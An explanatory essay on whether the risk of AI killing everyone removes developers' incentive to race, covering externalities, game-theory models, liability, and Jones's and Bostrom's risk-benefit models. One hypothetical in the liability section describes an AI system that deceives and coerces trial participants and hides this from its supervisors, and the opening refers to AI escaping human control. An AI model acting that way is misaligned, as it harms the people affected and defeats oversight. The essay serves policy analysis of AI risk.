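# Does the risk of killing everyone make racing irrational for each AI developer?

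## The argument that a shared catastrophe leaves no externality

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build the most capable AI systems first. Some participants in the current race, and many observers, think that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill everyone, including the developers. This section calls that outcome a catastrophe and its probability q. A developer is racing if it builds faster, or with fewer safeguards, than it would without rivals.

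Critics of the AI companies often explain racing the way economists explain pollution. A firm keeps the profit from what it does while other people suffer the harm, so the firm does too much of it. That explanation looks odd when the harm is a catastrophe, because a developer can't escape it the way a factory owner can escape pollution by living upstream. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says many readers will ask why anyone is building AI if the builders die too. It offers a cynic's answer, that each builder expects somebody else to build it anyway and may as well get rich first.

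### The argument in steps

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 June 2024, Matthew Barnett objected that AI developers bear an existential risk along with the rest of society, so it was unclear to him whether they have any incentive to race dangerously "if they are fully rational and informed of all relevant facts". He was replying to *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024), a post announcing a report by the charity Founders Pledge. The condensed version of the report compared AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers and to banks whose failure endangers the whole financial system. Barnett had not yet read the full report.

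Spelled out, the shared-cost argument runs like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would kill its makers along with everyone else.
2. Developers therefore bear the cost of the catastrophe they risk.
3. Whoever bears the cost of an act has no incentive to overdo it.
4. So informed, rational developers have no incentive to race, and any racing comes from error.

This is stronger than what Barnett wrote in 2024, when he said "unclear" and granted that AI, like any technology, has negative externalities. He came close to the strong form on 11 May 2025, in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), which argued that humanity could simply decline to build AI that matches the ablest people at nearly everything. The essay described a coordination problem in which everyone may privately think the race is madness but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Barnett disputed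 this, arguing that extinction would also kill the engineers and investors, so they could not shift the harm onto outsiders as a polluting factory does. He added that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would spread well beyond the winning company, and that a catastrophe would wipe out the billions of dollars in equity the companies hold. If the companies nonetheless seem to race, he said the explanation was "epistemic, not game-theoretic", meaning that they disagree about how fast the risk rises and how much growth is worth.

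The argument works only if "the cost" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3, and arguably it does not. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a household burns damp wood to save £30 a month on heating, and the smoke costs each of the forty households in the street, including that one, £5 a month. The household comes out £25 ahead, while the street as a whole is £170 worse off. There is still an externality even though the household bears a share of the harm, because it weighs only its own £5 against the £30 it saves and ignores the other £195.

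A catastrophe has the same structure. The developers die, but so do some eight billion other people, and the first two steps don't show that the developers bear the cost of those other deaths. Step 3 is roughly true of someone who bears the *whole* cost of an act, but Step 2 establishes only that developers bear their own part of it. Barnett partly concedes this in a 2025 comment claiming that each company's private reckoning contains "a big slice" of the social one, which means that some of the social cost is left out. Dying is much worse than £5 of smoke, so a developer's own part of the cost might be enough to stop it. That depends on how much the developer values its own survival and what it stands to gain, and the fact that everyone dies together does not settle either.

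### An externality or a knowledge problem

Barnett's alternative diagnosis can be right even if the shared-cost argument fails. He thinks the main danger comes from the difficulty of predicting what wide deployment of AI will do over long periods. Developers may then act unwisely because they do not foresee the consequences, even if they have no incentive to act badly.

Externalities and knowledge problems call for different policies. Economists' standard remedy for the smoke is a charge equal to the harm that falls on others, £195 a month in the example. Once the household has to pay for that harm, it puts out its fire, even though it has learned nothing new. The carbon tax, which *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes as popular among economists, works on the same principle. But a household whose stove is leaking carbon monoxide unnoticed into its own bedroom needs a detector rather than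 a tax, because it would stop at once if it knew. This is why Barnett concludes that large externalities point towards a tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect, if the benefits do not outweigh them, while a knowledge problem points towards research into how AI will unfold.

He is right to keep the two apart, but a risk can involve both. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* presents AI risk this way, as an externality that is harder to handle because people disagree about the harm and cannot tell when it will arrive. The remedies also depend on each other. No government can collect a tax after a catastrophe, so any charge would have to fall on the risk beforehand, and setting it takes some estimate of q. Research is a sufficient remedy only if developers would stop once they understood the danger, which is the point in dispute.

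Others still describe the risk as an externality like pollution, but on a larger scale. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh titled the opening section "The last externality".

The researcher Katja Grace had objected to the claim that informed developers would stop two years before Barnett's first comment. Her AI Impacts page, *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), argues that knowledge of an existential risk is unlikely to reliably remove the economic incentive to build such systems. One reason is that a person can have little to lose from running the risk compared with what they gain, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future. The other is a coordination problem, in which a person who expects others to take the same step anyway has even less to lose by taking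 it.

The word "reliably" makes the claim modest, and part of Grace's case concerns harm that arrives decades after the decision. A developer who expects to die of its own product next year is in a different position, but her basic point still applies. Most of the harm from extinction falls on others, so a person choosing for private gain will accept more risk than is best for society, even if they know exactly how large the risk is.

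### Gambles and games

Whether a personal loss is "small beside" a personal gain depends on how likely each is. The usual way to compare them is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A driver who skips a £5 parking fee and runs a 10% chance of a £40 fine saves £5 and loses £4 on average, for an expected gain of £1. There is no externality, because the driver alone pays the fine, yet the gamble is still worth taking. So a person can rationally risk a bad outcome even when they would bear the full personal loss from it.

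Let W (the prize) be how much better winning safely is for an AI developer than surviving without winning, and let L (the own loss) be how much worse the catastrophe is for the developer than that same outcome. If the developer has no rivals and the gamble ends in catastrophe with probability q, the gamble has a positive expected value when (1 − q) × W is larger than q × L. The two are equal when q is W / (W + L), the break-even risk.

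Rivals complicate this, because they may cause the catastrophe whatever the developer does. The developer's choice then depends on its added risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if it races minus the probability if it refrains. A camper on a dry hillside where twenty campfires already burn is in a similar position. If one more fire raises the chance of a deadly blaze from 10% to 10.5%, a camper who lights it faces a 10.5% danger, but going without would lower that by only half a percentage point.

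Game theorists have two standard models for choices that depend on a rival in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the better-known one with caps. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each can keep the cap or give it to the other. Bill does best to keep his whether Rose gives hers away, which leaves him with two, or keeps hers, which leaves him with one instead of none. The same reasoning applies to Rose, so both keep their caps, though both would have preferred to swap. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which the selfish move (racing, when the model is applied to AI) is each side's best choice whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint.

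In a stag hunt, by contrast, restraint is best if the other side refrains, and racing is best if the other side races. Two neighbours who agree to carry a wardrobe downstairs together are in a stag hunt. Each is glad to help if the other turns up, but would rather stay at home than turn up alone. Neither has a reason to break the agreement unless they doubt that the other will keep it.

The AI race can be either game, depending on q. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026 under the name Ikaxas, shows this with a simple model. If neither of two developers builds, both get 0. If one builds, then with probability 1 − q it gains W and the other loses the same amount, and with probability q both suffer the catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses cancel on average and only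 the risk of catastrophe is left. Suppose that the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that W is 1 and L is 9. The average payoffs to one developer are then:

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival refrains | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It refrains, the rival races | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, the developer does better by racing whether the rival refrains (+0.50 rather than 0) or races (−0.45 rather than −1.40). Yet if both race, both end up worse off than if they had both refrained, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, racing against a rival that refrains is worse than refraining, and the game is a stag hunt. The switch comes at 10%, the break-even risk for these numbers; if the catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would come at 1%. The switching point doesn't depend on how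 bad it would be to lose to the rival, because that loss matters only when the rival races.

In this model, the catastrophe kills everyone, and both developers know q exactly. Racing is still the rational choice for each developer when q is 5%, and when q is 20% it is the rational choice for a developer that expects its rival to race. This counts against the shared-cost argument, according to which racing results from error. Externalities also remain between the two developers, even though both would die in the catastrophe.

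The result depends on the model's assumption that only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, which means a second racer adds no risk. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ikaxas acknowledges that if a loser's system could also kill everyone, refraining can become the best choice at high enough q, whatever the rival does. The conclusion of the shared-cost argument would then be correct, and an informed developer would not race even if a reckless rival did.

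Analysts have not agreed on which game describes the AI race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts its account of competition between the United States and China from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace warned against the arms-race comparison, saying that the AI itself may win this race. She argues that the right move depends, among other things, on how much slowing down improves safety and on whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

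### Three questions, often run together

The claim that the AI race is irrational can mean three things. It can mean that racing is a mistake for an individual developer, given what it would gain by winning, what it would lose in a catastrophe, how much its racing adds to the risk, and what it expects its rivals to do. It can mean that racing is bad for the developers as a group, so that all of them would be better off if none raced. Or it can mean that racing is bad for everyone, including the billions of people who have no part in the decision, after weighing what they would gain from AI against what they would lose.

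The answers can differ. In the table's 5% column, racing is not a mistake for either developer, but it is bad for the two of them together. If two developers instead expect to share an enormous fortune and would each gladly accept a 2% risk of death for it, racing no longer harms them as a group, by their own judgment. It may still be very bad for people who would face the same 2% risk and receive little of the fortune. Those people could not rely on a pact between the developers for protection, because neither developer wants one.

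Developers' behavior also does not show what would be rational for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She points out that speed is not necessarily the best selfish move just because many people are building AI very fast. This is consistent with her 2022 page, because people can have an incentive to take the risk even when they fully understand it, and those now racing may still have misjudged their own interests.

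Barnett's two comments address different questions. In 2024 he asked what a rational, informed developer would do. In 2025 he relied on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a social planner weighs faster growth in consumption against a one-time risk of extinction. Barnett observes that nothing in the model lets one party take the gains while another bears the risk. This is true because the planner is the model's only decision-maker. The model can help estimate how much risk would be worth taking for everyone, but it includes no rivals, so it cannot show that a developer with rivals would stop at the same point.

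## What a developer's own death does and does not count

A developer that dies in a catastrophe bears its own loss, L, in full. Suppose it gains an amount g by skipping a safety test, at some added risk of catastrophe. The cost to the developer is:

private cost = added risk × L

A developer that cares only about itself will race if g is larger than this. The cost to everybody is:

social cost = added risk × (L + the losses of everyone else)

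The externality is the social cost minus the private cost, which equals the added risk multiplied by everyone else's losses. The developer's own loss, L, is part of both costs, so it cancels out. A developer who would die in the catastrophe has a large L, and one who could survive it in a bunker has an L close to zero. The first has a stronger private reason to be careful, but the externality is the same size for both.

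Andrew Leigh's lecture on the Australian Treasury's website describes the same gap in efforts to reduce the risk of extinction. Each extra unit of effort benefits society more than it benefits whoever makes it, so people who weigh only their own benefit will do too little.

### Two developers and one safety step

A small example shows how this can go wrong even if nobody outside the industry exists. Two developers each value their own life at 1. Each can skip a safety step, which saves time and money worth 0.015 to it. In other words, it would accept a risk of death of up to 1.5% to get the saving. Skipping the step also adds one percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe that kills both developers. The average payoffs to one of them, compared with both taking the step, are:

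| | The other takes the step | The other skips it |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the step | 0 | −0.010 |
| It skips the step | +0.005 | −0.005 |

If the other developer takes the step, a developer that skips it gains 0.015 and loses 0.010 through the added risk of death, for a net gain of 0.005. If the other skips, the developer faces one percentage point of risk that it can't remove, and skipping as well improves its position by 0.005, from −0.010 to −0.005. So both skip, and both end up at −0.005 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone knows the risk exactly and counts their own death in full. Each developer ignores the 0.010 loss that its decision to skip imposes on the other.

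The example works without a prize for finishing first, because skipping saves the same amount whatever the rival does. The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that a second racer adds no risk, but in this example the second developer to skip adds as much risk as the first.

The two developers face a dilemma only if the saving is between 0.010 and 0.020. If it were smaller, neither would skip, and if it were larger, both would skip and be better off by their own judgment. The range widens as more developers join. With ten of them, each still gains 0.005 by skipping, but if all ten skip, each faces ten percentage points of added risk and ends up at −0.085.

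If there are also eight billion bystanders who value their lives at 1, one percentage point of added risk means 80 million deaths on average, while the developer who causes it is better off by 0.005 of a life. Both developers would still be better off if they agreed to take the step, and so would the bystanders. But if the saving were 0.025, each developer would come out 0.005 ahead even when both skipped the step, so they would have no reason to make an agreement. Everyone else would face a 2% risk of death and get none of the saving.

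In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines a founder who takes a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world for a 50% chance of making $100 billion, an expected gain of $50 billion. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the risk to the founder's own life costs about $10, and the risk to everyone's lives costs $80 billion. The bet is therefore excellent for the founder, even counting their own death, but bad for the world.

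These comparisons set the developer's gain against everyone's loss and leave out what other people might gain. Barnett is right that some of the benefits of AI would spread widely, so the net effect on other people depends on how large the benefits and the risks are. If launching a month earlier also brought forward a treatment that cut every bystander's risk of death by two percentage points, skipping the safety step would do them more good than harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments can reward such benefits directly with grants, prizes and tax credits, so they needn't excuse developers from liability for the risks as a disguised subsidy.

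### Drivers also risk their own lives

In the more familiar case of road traffic, drivers impose accident costs on one another even though they can die in the crashes they cause. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006) measured those costs in *The Accident Externality from Driving*.

The argument starts from two cars that collide when one of them runs a red light. Each car suffers damage D. The crash would not have happened if either driver had taken the subway, so each driver's decision to drive added 2D to the total damage. But together they pay only 2D, an average of D each. A court can shift the cost from the careful driver to the careless one, which encourages careful driving. But no way of dividing the 2D between them can make both drivers pay the full 2D that each would have saved by staying off the road. They would have to pay 4D in total, with the extra 2D going to someone else, such as the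 government.

This matters in practice only if an extra driver makes the roads more dangerous for others. But heavier traffic could also slow everyone down and make crashes milder. Crowded states have more reason to build safe roads, so simply comparing them with empty ones could mislead. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic therefore looked at how insurance costs changed within each US state as its traffic density changed between 1987 and 1995, allowing for nationwide trends and for differences in alcohol consumption, hospital costs, weather and the share of young men. Errors in the mileage data would tend to hide the effect, so in some estimates they corrected for these errors using the numbers of registered vehicles and licensed drivers.

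In California, one more typical driver raised other drivers' insurance costs by an estimated $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the model. The average Californian driver paid $744 in premiums in 1996. On these figures, drivers paid only about 20% to 30% of the insured accident costs that their driving added. In North Dakota, where the roads are much emptier, the estimated cost to others was $10 a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

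The upper Californian figure should be treated with some caution, because Edlin and Karaca-Mandic published an *Erratum* in 2007, and *Traffic Congestion and Accident Externality*, a later study that applied their method to Japan, gives the Californian range as $1,725 to $2,432. Its estimate of the cost in Kyoto, where traffic is about as dense, is much lower, at $248 to $802 per driver.

These estimates also cover only costs that insurance pays for, and the effect of traffic density on deaths was not statistically significant. Levitt and Porter's *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?* (2001), a study of fatal crashes, provides better evidence on deaths. It estimates that legally drunk drivers pose 13 times the risk of sober ones and impose a cost on others of at least 30 cents per mile driven. Drunk drivers also endanger themselves, and many presumably misjudge the danger, but correcting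 that error would not remove the externality.

The comparison with AI understates the problem in one respect. A typical crash involves two or three vehicles, so each driver bears a substantial share of the harm, whereas a developer's own death would be one of about eight billion deaths.

### When the shared-cost argument holds

An informed, selfish developer would still stop in some cases. One is when it knows that its system will kill everyone and that nobody else will build such a system if it holds back. It then has no chance of winning safely, and its added risk is 100 percentage points. It has no reason to continue unless it expects to enjoy large gains before the catastrophe or places little value on its own life. Anyone who takes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally, and thinks that rivals would also stop, believes that developers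 are in this situation.

The argument also holds for a developer that values every other life as much as its own, because its own expected loss then equals society's. In theory, far less concern for others would be enough. In the safety-step example, if the developer gives each stranger's life one sixteen-billionth of the weight it gives its own, the eight billion bystanders together count for half a life. The expected loss from skipping the step then rises from 0.010 to 0.015, and skipping no longer yields a net gain.

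But people's concern for strangers may not add up like this. AI Impacts imagines someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off, and who thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity's existence. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, the risk is therefore equivalent to losing less than a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would be a much greater loss. The case is invented, so it doesn't show what real developers value, but it does show that someone can sincerely care about humanity and still go ahead, if they care about it as one large thing among several rather than as eight billion separate lives.

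In the remaining case, the gain is too small to justify even the private risk. If skipping the step saved 0.008 instead of 0.015, neither developer would skip it, whatever the other did. Skipping would still expose the bystanders to the same risk, but self-interest would be enough to prevent it. This is probably the best version of Barnett's argument, since it requires neither certainty nor altruism, only that dying is bad enough and likely enough to outweigh what a developer stands to gain.

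Whether that is true depends on the size of the risk. With a saving of 0.015, a selfish developer stops once its added risk is above 1.5 percentage points. If society counted only that saving as a benefit, it would want the developer to stop at about two chances in a trillion. Between those two levels, a selfish developer goes ahead even though the expected harm to society is larger than the gain. A high estimate of the danger therefore helps the shared-cost argument, because it gives the developer a serious reason to consider its own death. The externality is most harmful when the risk is small enough for one person to dismiss but still terrible for eight billion people together.

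Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, put a similar challenge to Weil. He said that many people who worry about AI put the probability of disaster above 10%, not at one in a million, and asked how anyone can tell whether developers are ignoring other people's losses or misjudging their own. Weil pointed out that a specific system may carry much less risk than AI development as a whole. But he accepted that making developers pay for harm would do little to restrain those who don't believe in the danger. He would add compulsory insurance for such developers, so that a more cautious insurer also has to judge the risk.

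### Making developers pay for the rest

When self-interest does not make people careful enough, the usual legal remedy is liability. Someone who blasts rock will take more care if they must compensate every neighbour the debris hits. This works only if the victim can sue and the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a defendant without enough money "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists being judgment-proof among the reasons firms take too little care, because a firm cannot lose more than it has.

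In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. A company that expects a million deaths to bankrupt it has no further financial reason to prevent two million.

Extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave no victims to bring a suit, no court to hear it and no company to pay. Governments sometimes cover risks that private insurers won't, such as terrorism and nuclear accidents, but they couldn't pay after extinction either, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Legal liability for the catastrophe itself therefore adds nothing to the developer's private cost.

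Weil explains in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He would therefore collect the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A defendant pays punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm it did to the person suing. Courts normally use them against malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would use them to charge a developer for risking a catastrophe that did not happen.

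His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so Weil would have the court award each participant another $20 million. If developers expect such awards, they have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe before any accident happens.

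The scheme would need a change in US law. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. In this example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil told AXRP that he didn't expect courts to make the change on their own, although legislatures could. Harvard College (2026) announced a February 2026 talk in which he would present the damages as one part of a package. The package also includes strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

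The insurance requirement doesn't solve the problem of extinction by itself, because the insurer would be dead too and would never have to pay. It therefore has no financial reason to charge for that risk unless the risk could also cost it money in smaller cases. The punitive damages are meant to create that cost.

One objection is that developers might prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. A company could train its system never to mislead patients, for example, without changing whatever might lead the system to seize power. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen, but replied that damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This is the right test, but courts would have to know how the two risks are connected, and Weil says that much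 of the technical work is still to be done.

Others doubt that a jury could estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets the standard as what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated at the time, and allows a range of acceptable answers. Weil adds that regulators must also estimate the risk, and do so before they have seen how a system fails, which is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation because the risk is hard to measure.

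A more serious limit is the number of near misses. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if 1,000 near misses occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if ten occur. He told AXRP that the largest current policies cover about $10 billion, so with 1,000 near misses, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, which is 8,000 times as much.

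So the scheme could charge developers for only a small fraction of the harm from extinction, but that might be enough to change what they do. In the safety-step example, an expected charge above 0.005 would make each developer take the step, even though the harm to bystanders is 80 million lives. Such a small charge works because the developer's own risk of death already cancels two-thirds of its gain from skipping the step. It would do much less to deter a developer that expected an enormous prize.

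Trout thinks that damages for near misses would send developers too vague a signal, and that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He would instead have each developer pay the government a fee for every large training run, whether or not anything later went wrong. The fee would rise with the estimated risk, based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this method rewards honesty as long as most other respondents answer honestly. Developers would still be tempted to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

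A fee of this kind requires no plaintiff, trial or near miss, but a government must be willing to impose it, which is a problem if governments are racing too. In his essay, Weil concedes a similar problem with liability, which he thinks would do little to deter a state that builds AI itself, because the law generally shields governments from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

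## How much risk of death the prize could justify

Suppose a developer has no rivals, so the catastrophe can happen only if it builds the system. The risk it adds is then all of q. A company has no life to lose, so we can treat the developer as one person, such as a founder who makes the decision and cares only about what happens to them.

### The break-even risk

On average, the founder's gamble is worth:

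(1 − q) × W − q × L = W − q × (W + L)

Each extra percentage point of risk replaces a chance of the prize with an equal chance of death, so it lowers the founder's average payoff by one hundredth of W + L. That average falls to zero when q reaches the break-even risk, W / (W + L), which is 10% if death is nine times as bad as winning is good and 50% if it is exactly as bad. W and L have no natural unit, but the break-even risk depends only on their ratio.

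The same formula, turned round, gives the prize that would justify a particular risk:

W = L × q / (1 − q)

A 1% risk requires a prize worth about a hundredth of L. A 50% risk requires a prize as large as L, a 99% risk requires one 99 times as large, and no finite prize justifies certain death.

This is how people can accept small risks of death for money without being willing to sell their lives. A roofer might take an extra $1,000 a year for work that adds a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Ten thousand roofers who did this would together receive $10 million for one expected death, which is what economists mean when they value a life at $10 million. But hardly any roofer would agree to die for $10 million, and few would accept a 50% chance of death for it. The required prize grows faster than the risk, and each extra dollar does less for the person who receives it. An extra $1,000 that might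 clear a roofer's debt would barely be noticeable to someone who already had millions.

### What winning might bring

A founder who wins the race safely might get wealth, power, fame, a say in how the future goes, and a much longer life. In other dangerous work, some of the reward can outlast the worker. A mountaineer who dies on a first ascent may still become famous, and a miner's life insurance supports the miner's children. If AI killed everyone, the founder would lose even these lasting rewards, because nobody would be left to inherit the founder's shares or remember the founder's name.

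Every part of the prize requires humanity to survive, but only some parts require the founder to survive. If a founder won the race safely and died of a heart attack a week later, the fortune, the reputation and the influence on the future would remain, but the founder would miss out on the longer life and anything else they had wanted to enjoy in person. The only rewards that would not be lost in a catastrophe are those the founder had already enjoyed, such as years of high pay and public attention.

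People disagree about how the prize compares with staying alive. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* first argued that even a modest chance of killing everyone is worth avoiding, because winning isn't nearly as good for the winner as death is bad. The commenter changed their mind in the same comment, because building advanced AI quickly could decide whether a person dies of old age or lives "approximately forever". Ikaxas replied that government officials probably don't consider life extension in their decisions, but that the heads of AI companies might well.

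Money may also matter less to founders than outsiders assume. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom suspects that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is driven more by glory and ambition than by commercial incentives. This is a guess about one man, but founders' motives affect how much risk the prize can justify. Extra wealth is worth less to someone who already has plenty, while extra years of life may not lose value in the same way.

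### How much risk unlimited wealth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, quantifies this with the social-planner model that Barnett relied on in 2025. In the simplest version, everyone gains and loses alike, so population size cancels out and the planner accepts the same risk that a typical person would accept for themselves.

In that version, each year of running a powerful AI system raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year. If a 40-year-old's life is worth $10 million and they have 40 years left, each year of life is worth $250,000, about six times what they consume. One more year of AI gives them a gain worth 10% of their consumption and an expected loss of 1% of six times their consumption, or 6%, so the planner should start. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what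 they consume, and the planner should stop when it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year is as good as going from $4 million to $8 million. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

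Jones describes the 1% annual risk as made up, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 2% a year, the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the 10% gain, so the planner never starts, even under logarithmic utility.

Jones's second model is closer to the founder's gamble, because the risk comes all at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either everyone dies immediately or the survivors get the benefits. The model gives these break-even risks:

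| Value of each doubling of consumption | Growth of 10% a year | 10% growth, and mortality halves | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, and mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption justifies little risk in the lower two rows, because wellbeing there has a ceiling. In the middle row, an average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling. Unlimited consumption would add the last seventh, so W is 1, L is 6, and the break-even risk would be one in seven, or 14%, if incomes otherwise stayed the same. Jones's figure is half of that because ordinary growth would provide part of the gain without the risk.

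Someone who is already rich has even less to gain. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. On the assumptions of the middle row, leaving out ordinary growth, a founder who consumes $4 million a year, 100 times the American average, is 699/700 of the way to the ceiling. Unlimited wealth would then justify a risk of one in 700, or about 0.14%.

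Logarithmic utility, by contrast, implies that the same founder should accept a 30% chance of death to go from $4 million a year to $400 million. Few people with $4 million a year would take that bet, which is a reason to doubt the logarithmic curve at high incomes. Jones also finds it unappealing that, if utility has no upper limit, unlimited consumption would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty.

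Money alone is therefore a weak reason for a rich founder to risk death. It could be a stronger reason if the founder wants it for something other than consumption, such as influence over politics or the next company, but then the prize is really power.

### Why longer life changes the answer

Halving mortality in Jones's table raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In the middle row, this raises the break-even risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life, unlike extra dollars, don't lose value as a person gets richer. Jones says lower mortality and the risk of extinction are in the same units, because each is a change in the chance of staying alive.

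Lower mortality matters most to people with little use for more money. The model values each future year 1% less than the year before, and annual mortality of 1% brings the total discount to about 2% a year. Halving mortality cuts the discount to 1.5%, which makes the founder's remaining life worth a third more. W is then a third of L, so the break-even risk is 25%, compared with only 0.14% for unlimited wealth.

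If people did not discount the future, doubling their lifespan would make W equal to L and justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones reaches the same figure for a planner who adds up the lives of every generation. He also finds that a planner who discounts the future very little would accept a risk of about 90% to halve mortality, largely because so many future people would live longer, which would not matter to a founder who cares only about their own life.

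### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the argument from longer life much further. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person, and Bostrom has warned for decades that it could cause extinction. He compares building it to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die in surgery but will certainly die without treatment. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

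The paper considers only people who already exist. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which would give them an average of 1,400 years. Winning would therefore add 1,360 years and the catastrophe would take away 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the break-even risk would be 33%.

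The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before. With his other assumptions unchanged, this lowers the break-even risk to about 44%. At the same discount rate, if life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the figure would be about 72%.

We also can't assume that people are willing to gamble with their lifespans. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If every year counted equally, the toss would be a fair bet, so people who refuse it must value the extra years less than the ones they already expect, or dislike the risk. When Bostrom allows for this, using a typical estimate from research on health decisions, the recommended delays get somewhat longer, but his general conclusion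 still holds.

Most of the paper is about when to launch a superintelligence rather than whether to. A patient who would accept a 50% chance of dying in surgery should still wait a year if the risk will then be 20%. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which does not discount the future, the delay depends on the risk today and on how much of it safety research removes each year:

| Risk today | Safety research removes 10% of the risk a year | Safety research removes 50% of the risk a year |
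|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

When research removes 10% of the risk each year, each of the delays in that column ends when the risk has fallen to about 19%. When it removes half, they end at about 3%. At that point, another year of waiting would allow as many deaths from ordinary causes as the added safety would prevent. Both risks are far below the break-even risk of 97%, which is therefore a poor guide to what a founder should accept today if waiting is possible. That figure is the most anyone should accept when the choice is now or never, and a developer with no rivals rarely faces that choice.

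Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before a system capable of superintelligence exists and the time between its creation and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can test it directly. He therefore often recommends an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

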